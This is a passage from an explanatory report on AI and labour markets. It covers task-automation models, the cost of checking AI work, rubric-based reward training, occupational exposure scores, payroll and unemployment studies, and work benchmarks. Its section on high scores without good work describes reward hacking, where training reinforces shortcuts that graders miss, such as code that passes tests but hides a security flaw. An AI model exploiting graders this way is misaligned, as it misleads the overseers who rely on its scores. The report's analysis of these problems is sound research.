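If capital is 100 times as productive as labour in the core and σ is 2, capital must be ten times as productive as labour in the periphery before firms use it there. If σ is instead 0.5, it need only be one-hundredth as productive as labour, because core output is so plentiful that more of it is worth little. Farboodi and colleagues stress that a more productive core draws computing away from the periphery, but the formula implies that this delays automation there only when σ is above 1. Weak spillovers delay it whether or not σ is above 1.

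Full automation also takes a long time if the amount of capital is fixed. Labour's share of tasks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the productivity of capital, which rises only as data accumulates, and each further gain requires a larger addition of data. When σ is below 1/η, labour's share eventually declines as a power law, in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. With η at 0.2, the exponent is −1/4, so time must increase sixteenfold for the share to halve. If people still did 4% of tasks after 10 years, they would do 2% after 160. Under exponential decline, every halving would take the same amount of time.

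Automation can start fast and still slow down near the end. In one of the economists' simulations, machines take over about 95% of tasks before the pace clearly slows. The slowdown also depends on assuming a fixed supply of capital, which may fit a period when supply chains limit computing. In a version where households save and invest, capital and data reinforce each other, and machines take over every task in a finite time.

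The model gives reasons to expect a certain order but no dates, because its time scale and parameters are illustrative. It also assumes that data is freely available to every producer. That is roughly true of public code, but a law firm's contracts and a manufacturer's records of its decisions are usually private, so such data may build up more slowly than the model implies.

### When checking is the scarce resource

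Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it separately. The cost to automate equals the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. As computing grows, this cost falls quickly. The cost to verify is

wage × feedback delay ÷ the checker's experience.

An error that a compiler catches comes to light in milliseconds, while a mistake in a venture capital investment takes years to emerge. Nobody spends those years checking, but the investor remains responsible for any undiscovered mistake, and the economists count that responsibility as a cost.

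Monitoring tools can lower the cost to verify by revealing errors sooner, but human experience grows more slowly than computing and may even shrink. People learn to judge work partly by doing it, so automating junior tasks removes the practice that future checkers would have had. In the simplified version of the model, halving practice time eventually halves experience, which doubles the cost to verify at a given wage.

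A firm automates a task if automating it costs less than the wage, and can afford to check the work if verifying it costs less than a budget that depends on the stakes. These two tests divide tasks into four zones. Each example below refers to an occupation's typical work.

| Zone | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Low | Affordable | Bookkeeper: the accounts must match the bank's records |
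| Runaway risk | Low | Too high | Financial adviser: a flaw in a pension plan may take decades to appear |
| Human artisan | High | Affordable | Plumber: a leak soon shows |
| Pure tacit | High | Too high | Chief executive: strategy depends on unrecorded context, and results take years |

As computing becomes cheaper, tasks move out of the artisan and tacit zones. A chief executive's strategic work would move into the runaway-risk zone unless ways of checking it also improved.

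Wei and Karpathy expect work that is hard to check to be automated late, because machines cannot practise it. But Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate some of it early, without proper checks, because the savings are immediate while the losses come later or fall on someone else. Strict liability for errors would make firms spend more on checking.

The two forecasts conflict less if the costs of automating and checking a task are linked. In the economists' model, a long feedback delay raises only the cost to verify. If the delay also makes training harder, most tasks that are expensive to check will be expensive to automate too, and the runaway-risk zone will be small. The zone grows if models can learn to produce professional-looking work from written records, without anyone scoring the results. Financial advice and contracts seem vulnerable because there are many documents to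 imitate and their flaws can stay hidden for years.

### Training without an automatic score

AI has improved even at tasks that a program cannot score, such as producing most professional documents. GPT-5.4 did as well as professionals, or better, on most tasks in GDPval, which tests this kind of work. Models may have gained much of this ability from recorded work or from practice at other tasks. Developers have also found ways to score work that has no single correct answer.

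One way is to use a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer that an AI grader can apply one by one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used language models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, working from a reference answer. They then trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, on the questions, using GPT-4o mini to grade its attempts. Each criterion has a weight, and the simplest scoring rule divides the weight of the criteria an answer meets by the total weight. An automatic check is a special case of a rubric, with only one criterion.

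The researchers tested the method on 1,000 medical conversations kept out of training. The model scored 23.9% when trained with a grader that marked each practice answer from 1 to 10 with no further guidance. The score rose to 31.7% when the grader had a reference answer, and to 32.0% when it had a rubric written without one. Rubrics based on reference answers did best, at 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for rubrics written by human experts. Expert knowledge still helped, but experts did not have to grade every attempt or even write the criteria. A fixed list of general criteria worked worse than a separate rubric for each question.

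Some of the improvement carried over to a different kind of test. After training with science rubrics, the model scored up to 7% higher on difficult multiple-choice science questions than one trained with plain marks out of 10. This is better evidence of real learning than the medical result, because multiple-choice answers are checked against a key. GPT-4o mini graded the medical answers in both training and evaluation, so the model may have partly learned that grader's preferences. Both tests also consist of answering questions, which is very different from running a department.

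*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports wider transfer. In one experiment, developers replaced programmed checks with experts' single-point criteria, and models of 4 billion to 235 billion parameters improved on agent tests they had not seen in training. In another, combining automatic scores for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has the grader compare two answers and reason from general principles instead of relying on a fixed checklist. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) proposes using experts' criteria to give agents frequent partial scores. That could help with long tasks, where it is hard to tell from a single mark at the end which step went wrong.

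Farboodi and colleagues describe another approach, in which companies hope to train AI systems for whole white-collar jobs in virtual offices with an email inbox, a chat account, coding tools and a web browser. Other firms are trying to record how employees work. A virtual office meets two of Karpathy's conditions, because the model can start again and make many attempts. Someone still has to decide what counts as success, and a simulated customer may accept an offer that a real one would refuse. Farboodi and colleagues cite these projects as signs of where the industry is heading, but give no results on how well the training transfers to real offices.

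### High scores without good work

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned the score, including shortcuts the grader missed. Catalini and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their example is software that passes every functional test but contains a security flaw nobody tested for. Similarly, an AI tutor might raise students' satisfaction by giving them the answers, and so teach them less.

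Rubrics leave similar gaps. Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding a common error 0.9. Suppose a medical question has one of each, and the essential criterion is telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. An answer that omits this but meets the other three criteria still earns 1.9 of the 2.9 available points, or 66%. The researchers found that fixed weights could be brittle, and got their best results by letting the grader use the rubric to give one overall mark. This avoids adding up fixed weights but makes the score depend more on the grader's judgement.

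Even rare grading errors can do a lot of harm when the task is hard. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, and the grader recognises every success but also passes 2% of the failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 successes and 198 failures would pass, so about two-thirds of the attempts that training reinforces would be wrong. If the model succeeded half the time, with the same grader, failures would make up only about 2% of the attempts that pass. These errors therefore matter most when a model is just starting to learn a skill.

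A second AI grader would help if it made different mistakes from the first. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems with similar training may share blind spots, so their agreement can give false confidence. Experts can look for such errors by checking a sample of the work themselves. They can write a test for each fault they find in code and run it on every later attempt with little effort, but they may have to wait years to learn that the grader was wrong about a business strategy.

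## Exposure scores and what employment data show

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up or perform. Researchers usually calculate it by averaging ratings of the tasks O*NET lists for the occupation, as Schaal did for his index. The score is not a forecast of job loss, because demand may grow and adoption may be slow.

### The 2023 ratings

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the ratings that many later researchers have used or compared their own with. Each task gets one of three scores:

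- 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality;
- 0.5 if halving the time would take extra software built on top of the model;
- 0 otherwise.

Suppose an occupation has four equally important tasks that score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Its exposure is the average, 0.5. Exposure would be 0.25 if only the tasks that need no extra software counted, and 0.75 if every task that AI could speed up counted in full.

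By the human raters' count, 3% of American workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone. The share rises to about 19% if software that might be built later is counted at half weight, and up to 49% if it is counted in full. The half weight is a convention to allow for the extra investment the software would need, and nobody measured how much it would cost or how long it would take to write.

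In terms of the replacement condition, and ignoring the small cost of running the model, a score of 1 means roughly that checking the AI's work and redoing its failures takes no more than half the time the task originally took. A task can therefore score 1 even if a person still spends half the original time on it.

The raters were the researchers themselves, contractors experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models, and GPT-4. Few had first-hand knowledge of the occupations, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the ratings. Some results look odd. For example, barbers scored as fairly exposed when every task counted equally, presumably because their listed tasks include paperwork as well as cutting hair.

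The ratings are also old and reflect what informed people thought possible in early 2023. The human raters were thinking of systems like GPT-3.5, which handled only text and code, and they treated image recognition as extra software. Occupations that depend on programming and writing scored high, while those that depend on science and critical thinking scored low. Developers had not yet made reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems a major stage of training. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a task is difficult for AI now.

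### From possible use to observed use

*Labor market impacts of AI*, by Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), introduced a measure called observed exposure, which combines the 2023 ratings with records of how people use Claude, the company's AI model. A task counts if the 2023 raters thought AI could speed it up and the records show that people use Claude for it enough at work. Fully automated use gets full weight and assistance gets half. The economists then average the tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

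Take a job in which AI does tasks that fill 40% of working time, assists with another 30% and has no part in the remaining 30%. Observed exposure is

0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55.

Very different jobs can have the same score. A job with 10% of its time automated and the other 90% assisted by AI scores 0.55, and so does one with 55% automated and the other 45% unchanged.

In computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 ratings imply that AI could speed up 94% of the work, but Anthropic puts observed exposure at 33%. Part of the gap comes from how Anthropic measures exposure. Assistance gets only half weight, so if people used Claude to help with every task but never to automate one, the score would be 50%. The measure also leaves out work that people do with other companies' models. But some tasks that AI could speed up do hardly appear in the records. The 2023 raters gave authorising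 prescription refills a full score of 1, yet Anthropic's economists have not seen Claude do it. They suggest that legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checks can delay use.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives come next, largely because firms have built Claude into their own software for that work, and data entry keyers are at 67%. About 30% of workers have no observed exposure, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders and dishwashers. Zero exposure means that use fell below the economists' minimum, so workers in these jobs may still use Claude occasionally.

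Observed exposure can't fully correct the 2023 ratings because it starts from them. If the raters wrongly judged a task to be beyond AI, the task scores zero no matter how often people now use Claude for it. Such tasks made up only 3% of Claude use in Anthropic's earlier reports, so the error is probably small so far.

The economists compared their scores with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. For every ten percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower, while the 2023 ratings alone showed no such relationship. This mildly supports counting actual use. But the projections are forecasts, and they could agree with the scores because both reflect the same expectations about which jobs are at risk.

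### Microsoft's and Google's rankings

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) analysed 200,000 American conversations with Copilot, the company's chatbot, from January to September 2024, rather than ratings of what should be possible. For each conversation, an AI classifier separately matched what the user wanted and what the chatbot did to O*NET's list of 332 general work activities, such as answering customers' inquiries. When someone asks how to mend a dishwasher, for example, the user is repairing equipment but the chatbot is giving technical advice.

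An activity counts towards an occupation's score only if it accounts for at least 0.05% of use. Its contribution is then

completion rate × scope × importance to the occupation,

where scope is the proportion of conversations in which Copilot showed that it could handle at least a moderate share of the activity. If Copilot completes 80% of the requests for an activity, passes the test for scope in half of them, and the activity makes up 20% of the occupation by importance, it adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08. The absolute scores depend heavily on the 0.05% threshold, so the ranking means more than the numbers.

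In Microsoft's scores, media and communication workers have the highest average among the smaller occupational groups, at 0.38. Sales representatives for services score 0.35, and information and record clerks 0.33. Nursing assistants and home health aides score 0.04, and forest workers 0.03. Across occupations, the scores have a correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 ratings, which is good evidence that the early raters had the broad pattern right. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses Microsoft's scores as part of its own exposure categories.

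Baggage porters, bellhops and concierges score 0.30 as a group, slightly above computer occupations at 0.29. Concierges spend much of their time answering questions, which chatbots do well, but the group's higher score is not a good reason to expect hotels to replace porters before software firms replace programmers. The classification is also uncertain. People who checked a sample of conversations agreed only moderately with one another about which activities were present, and slightly less with the classifier.

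*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures, based on almost 15 million interactions with Google's AI products, mainly its Gemini models, over two weeks in April 2026. It found that people used AI in 68% of occupations, which together employ 88% of American workers. But in the median occupation with notable use, they used it for only 21% of tasks, and they used it for at least three-quarters of tasks in only 3% of all occupations.

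*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), built from public chat records, puts the share of occupations at that depth even lower, at 0.4%, and contrasts it with 4% in Anthropic's early data. These percentages depend partly on sample size and on how many users a task needs before it counts. Google's researchers required at least 25 users per task, and more tasks will reach any such minimum in a larger sample.

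Google's and Anthropic's findings differ more on how much use is automation. In work that requires judgement or creativity, users tried to hand over a whole task in fewer than 10% of the Google interactions. Anthropic classed 43% of all Claude use in its early data as automation. The two figures are hard to compare, because Google's covers only one type of work and the companies define automation differently. Google's sample also leaves out the content of paid traffic from businesses that build Gemini into their own software. A firm that automates its customer service would probably do it this way, so Iscenko and colleagues may well have missed some automation. They say that their sample may under-represent business use.

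*AI in the Enterprise*, a follow-up at Microsoft by Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), covers the Copilot chat tool in Microsoft's office software. People in more than a million companies use the tool, almost entirely for work. They still often look things up with it, but Counts and colleagues found a relative shift towards producing content and communicating.

None of these counts measures how far firms have reorganised their work. They include both an employee who asks a chatbot to shorten an email and a department that has handed its invoices over to AI. Surveys suggest that nearly half of American workers use AI, but far fewer may work for an employer that has changed any jobs because of it.

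### Adding the cost of mistakes

All of these scores leave out what happens when the AI is wrong. Gao and Huang (2026) try to include it in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*. They had four language models rate 2,087 work activities for technical feasibility, from 0 to 3, and for the harm a failure could do, from 1 to 5. If a failure could lead to serious litigation (a harm rating of 4), the activity's automation score cannot exceed 0.3. If it could injure or kill someone (a rating of 5), the score is zero, however capable the AI is.

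This could explain why a task like authorising prescription refills scores 1 on the 2023 scale but does not appear in Claude's records. A task that could hurt a patient if done wrong would score zero here. Data scientists, whose mistakes seldom injure anyone directly, score about 0.70, while physical trades and high-stakes care work rank as the most resistant.

The researchers chose the limits of 0.3 and zero themselves rather than estimating them from what firms do. The veto is almost certainly too strict. It would rate driving as impossible to automate because a driving error can kill, yet Waymo's cars already carry passengers without a driver. Regulators and insurers care about how often accidents happen as well as how bad they could be. An employer can also let AI draft a risky document and have a qualified person approve it.

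The models' ratings of risk are less certain than their ratings of feasibility. Gao and Huang asked 31 experts to rate 100 of the activities. The experts' feasibility ratings correlated with the models' at 0.88, but their risk ratings correlated at only 0.53 to 0.57. On the activities that the models disagreed about most, managers and legal specialists gave an average risk rating of 2.86, compared with the models' 2.51. People who would have to answer for a mistake may see risks that a model misses, or they may be too cautious, and the data don't show which.

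### Where the rankings agree

| Measure | What raises the score | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks that AI could do in half the time | Work that relies on programming and writing | Manufacturing, agriculture, mining |
| Anthropic | Use of Claude at work, above all automated use | Programmers, customer service, data entry | Cooks, lifeguards, dishwashers |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Activities that Copilot completes | Media workers, sales representatives, record clerks | Forestry, grounds maintenance, nursing assistants |
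| Iscenko and colleagues | Use of Gemini relative to the number of workers | Financial and market analysts, software developers | Home health aides, fast-food workers, cashiers |
| Gao and Huang | Technical feasibility, limited by potential harm | Data scientists | Physical trades, high-stakes care |

All five put information work ahead of physical work, as does Schaal's theory-based index. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the usage data come from chatbots, which cannot do physical work. Home health aides would score low on such data even if a capable care robot were already on sale.

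Among office jobs, sales ranks near the top for Microsoft but is under-represented in Google's data, probably because the two companies count different things. When a chatbot compares two washing machines for a shopper, it does part of a salesperson's job, which raises Microsoft's score for sales even if no salesperson uses AI. Google's researchers compare each occupation's share of work-related AI use with its share of employment, and sales assistants make up a large part of the workforce but account for little of that use. Microsoft's ranking may therefore better show what customers could do without staff, while Google's may better show which workers have taken up AI.

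Exposure scores also differ for senior managers. Schaal rates management among the most exposed groups, but top executives score only 0.11 on Microsoft's scale. The relationship between exposure and pay is also unsettled. In Google's data, AI use rises steeply with an occupation's earnings, and the most exposed workers on Anthropic's measure earn 47% more than those with no exposure, while Tomlinson and colleagues find a correlation with wages of just 0.13. Their method counts every activity above the threshold equally, so heavy use by well-paid analysts does not raise their scores further.

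ChatGPT users do relatively more writing, and Claude users do relatively more coding and mathematics, so Claude's usage records alone would be poor evidence that programming is ahead of every other kind of office work.

### The payroll study

If exposure affects jobs, employment should have changed more in highly exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) test this with records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They divide occupations into five groups by the 2023 exposure ratings and compare employment across the groups at each age.

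The data show no sign of widespread job loss. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier.

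The 19% shortfall is relative to other young workers, and does not mean that a fifth of young people in exposed jobs lost them. The two exposed groups employed about 57% of workers this age at the start, so their decline alone would have cut the age group's employment by roughly 6%. Growth in other jobs offset most of that, leaving the total down by just under 2%.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer newcomers. After 2022, the rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. Base pay has changed little by comparison, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

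Brynjolfsson and colleagues use Anthropic's data to separate automated from assisted use. For the youngest group, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher in automated use. The difference was about four points at ages 26 to 30 and smaller still for older workers. Occupations with more assisted use showed no such decline, and their employment growth was slightly faster for workers over 40. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office work would not obviously vary with how people use Claude.

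The economists suggest that AI affects young workers more because it replaces textbook knowledge, which is much of what a new graduate brings, and complements the tacit knowledge that comes with experience. Growth in junior employment was weaker in occupations that rely more on formal knowledge, but that pattern is no longer statistically significant once the economists control for the share of graduates in the occupation.

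### Interest rates, remote work and education

If demand for accountancy had fallen overall, older accountants should have suffered too, but there is no comparable gap in employment among experienced workers. This does not rule out other causes that affect only young workers in exposed occupations, and critics have proposed several.

Google economists blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reported. Rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and could have made firms cautious about hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026) point instead to remote work, which may make firms less willing to hire juniors, for example because beginners may be harder to train remotely. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, they find that the link between AI exposure and employment weakens considerably once they account for remote work.

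Brynjolfsson and colleagues test these explanations by comparing workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed, using firms they can follow back to 2018.

| What they control for | Difference in employment growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home, on Lambert and Schindler's measure | −15.2 | 4.6 |
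| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. The measure of sensitivity to rates is based on changes before 2020 that mainly affected goods production, so it may not capture what happened to office jobs in 2022. But the gap also kept growing after rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which is difficult to explain if rates were the main cause.

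Remote work explains a small part of the gap in these data. The gap also appears in exposed jobs that people mostly cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When the Stanford economists repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The two teams use different data, and one defines juniors by the seniority of their role while the other uses age, so neither result disproves the other.

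Education is a more serious problem. Controlling for it halves the estimate, and with all three controls the remainder is no longer distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their schooling in the pandemic. Or the control may remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at what degrees teach. The economists treat the two estimates, about −18 and −9, as a range. More data of the same kind may not narrow it much, because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth, which leaves little to compare exposed graduate jobs with.

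In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment still fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and rose in the least exposed, and the gap extends to workers up to age 30. The pandemic's effect on college education cannot easily explain this gap, because few of these workers are graduates.

The timing of the decline raises another doubt. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) traces it to a time before the technology was in wide use, and SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, dates similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain from 2022. Exposed occupations had done unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. In the payroll records, the relative position of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen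 by about 30. By late 2022 the fall had cancelled out the earlier rise, so the further drop of about 17 points since then is more than a return to normal.

The pattern is also weaker outside ADP's records. For 2022 to 2024, the payroll sample shows a gap of 13.2 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths. The American Community Survey, a large national survey, shows a gap of 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error. ADP's sample contains too many large firms, and following the same firms throughout leaves out new ones, which may hire differently. Including firms that open or close does not change the result much, but the very smallest businesses remain under-represented. The 19% is therefore not a reliable estimate for the country as a whole.

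### Unemployment and new jobs

Anthropic's economists tested their own exposure scores against the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate. They compared changes in unemployment after ChatGPT's release between the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30% who have none. Unemployment rose very slightly more in the exposed group, by an amount indistinguishable from zero. Anthropic estimates that the method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a doubling of unemployment among the most exposed workers, from 3% to 6%. The result is therefore evidence against large-scale displacement so far.

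This test could easily miss a drop in junior hiring. In the payroll sample, 22- to 25-year-olds are less than a tenth of all workers, so an 11% fall in their employment would amount to about 1% of jobs. Many of those affected would also not be counted as unemployed from an exposed occupation. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had a job are not assigned to an occupation. Others go back to university or take different work.

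The economists therefore looked at the share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a new job each month. In occupations with no exposure, the rate stayed at about 2%. In the most exposed occupations, it has fallen by about half a percentage point since the two rates diverged in 2024. Entry into exposed jobs since ChatGPT's release was on average 14% lower than in 2022, a result that is only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 showed no such fall. TechInformed reported that the company corrected its chart of these rates three days after publication because the labels of the two groups were swapped.

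This result agrees with the payroll study on who is affected and how, although it uses a different source and exposure score. However, both scores use the 2023 ratings, and both tests compare occupations rather than comparing employers who use AI with those who do not. Any other change since 2022 that discouraged firms from hiring beginners for desk jobs would produce much the same result in both.

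The Stanford economists compare jobs within the same firm. If a company freezes recruitment because sales are poor, hiring should fall in both exposed and unexposed jobs, so the comparison removes that effect. Young workers in exposed jobs still tend to do worse, though the precision of the estimates depends on which firms are in the sample. The method does not show whether a firm uses AI.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would address that question, but adopters are not a random group. A growing company may buy AI because it has money to spend, and a struggling one because it wants to cut costs. Some employers may also reduce hiring before the technology arrives. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which a third of organisations expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. And if an adopter wins customers from a rival without AI, the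 rival loses the jobs, so the comparison would make AI look better for employment than it is.

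## Tests on complete pieces of work

A rater who scores exposure reads a task description, such as "process employees' expense claims", and judges whether AI could halve the time the task takes. A test on a complete piece of work requires the AI to do the task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use by the research group XLANG Lab, includes a task in which the AI submits an expense claim. The AI has to follow a written guide, operate an outdated website, find the right amount in untidy receipts, match it to emails and bank records, and look up the employee's details in an earlier report. It also has to ask the employee about one inconsistency, and a new email can change the claim while it is working. Each step might score 1 on an exposure scale, but an AI that enters the wrong amount has not processed the claim, even if it gets every other step right.

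### Professional documents and freelance projects

GDPval, the OpenAI test that supplied figures for the replacement condition, tests models on producing finished work such as slides, spreadsheets and reports. Patwardhan and colleagues had experienced professionals in 44 occupations turn their own work into 1,320 tasks. For 220 of these, other experts in the same occupation compared a professional's work with a model's, without being told which was which, and judged which was better. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the first seven models, with its work rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.4 later reached 83%.

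The expert graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally named itself. The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

More recent GDPval results mostly rank models against each other. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* gave GPT-5.4 a rating of 1667. By June, Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1932, according to an anonymous summary, Model Intelligence Tracker's *AI Benchmark Update* (2026). If the scale stayed the same, Fable 5 would win about 82% of comparisons with GPT-5.4. Neither rating measures how often a model matches a human expert.

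GDPval gives the model information that a worker would usually have to find. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, removing details such as where to look in the files, GPT-5 did worse. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on conversation, proprietary software or a lot of tacit knowledge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, therefore expect progress on such tests to accompany real usefulness, but do not think high scores would show that AI can do a whole digital profession.

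*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on larger projects, mostly bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Researchers from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI assembled 240 projects, each with a brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare each AI submission with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. Manus, the best of the first agents tested, passed on 2.5% of projects.

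GPT-5's work passed on only 1.7% of the freelance projects, although it had beaten the expert's on 39% of GDPval tasks. Many of the projects require video, audio or 3D models. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety less than eight months after the first results, reports that Fable 5 passed 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the increase may come from a higher spending limit and better tools. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original limit as $30 per project, whereas Fable 5 had $150, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised drafts and sent them back.

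At that price, the replacement condition may not hold. The projects cost $633 on average, so a 15.8% chance of success saves an average of about $100 of human work per attempt. If each Fable 5 attempt costs the full $150, a client who tries it first loses money on average, even if checking is free. An attempt that costs $50 could save money.

Checking the work also takes skill. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it submitted with the picture was crude and misshapen. A reviewer would have to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its pass rate on older models matched that of human evaluators, but the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's submissions, nearly three times as many as people did.

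In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a later round that included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, no model met the standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Eleven tasks from one employer are too few to rank occupations, but they show that the newest models still fell short on ordinary research and design work.

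### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation, tests how long a task AI models can complete. It has about 230 tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by the time skilled people need to complete it. A model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

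METR's first results, from March 2025, showed that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the updated set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A later correction to the statistics lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours.

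METR says that measurements of models' horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks long enough that the model often fails, and the longest tasks in the original set took people about 16 hours.

METR compares a model with an eight-hour horizon to a new employee or outside contractor working for eight hours, who lacks the knowledge that comes from months on a project. Such a horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can do a professional's daily work. The tasks also cover a small part of the economy, and METR expects horizons for other valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

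METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to nine domains, using other organisations' tests. In an early version, the horizons for software, science questions, mathematics contests, video understanding and Tesla's self-driving were roughly similar, but the horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about 100 times shorter. Epoch AI pointed out that people needed a median of 112 seconds for the tasks in the original OSWorld test, but the best systems completed little more than 40% of them.

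That weakness has since largely disappeared on short tasks. By mid-2026, Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in a revised version of the original test, so XLANG Lab built a harder one.

### Full completion and partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. A small team of trained annotators wrote about 90% of them, drawing on tutorials, discussions and their own experience, so the tasks are realistic but most are not records of paid work. Programs do most of the grading by checking the final state of the files and websites. An AI judge contributes 11.5% of the total score.

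Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. A system earns partial credit for the checkpoints it passes, but it must pass all of them to complete a task. In the first results, from June 2026, Opus 4.8 did best, earning 54.8% partial credit and completing 20.6% of tasks. GPT-5.5 earned 49.5% partial credit and completed 13.0% of tasks.

In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a paper by Qwen's developers, reported 21.2% full completion and 53.3% partial credit for their largest system. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figures include partial credit, so they should be compared with the partial-credit score of 54.8% rather than the full-completion score of 20.6%. Some teams also leave out tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, reports results for a subset of 82 tasks that work offline.

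The relevant figure depends on whether unfinished work is useful. A half-finished spreadsheet may save an accountant an hour, but a visa application with one wrong date may be worse than none. If only fully completed work counts, Opus 4.8 was still expensive. An attempt cost about $72 and, at a 20.6% success rate on a typical task, saved about 20 minutes of human work. An employer would have to pay the worker about $220 an hour to break even, again assuming that checking the work is free.

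### Why short tasks do not add up to long ones

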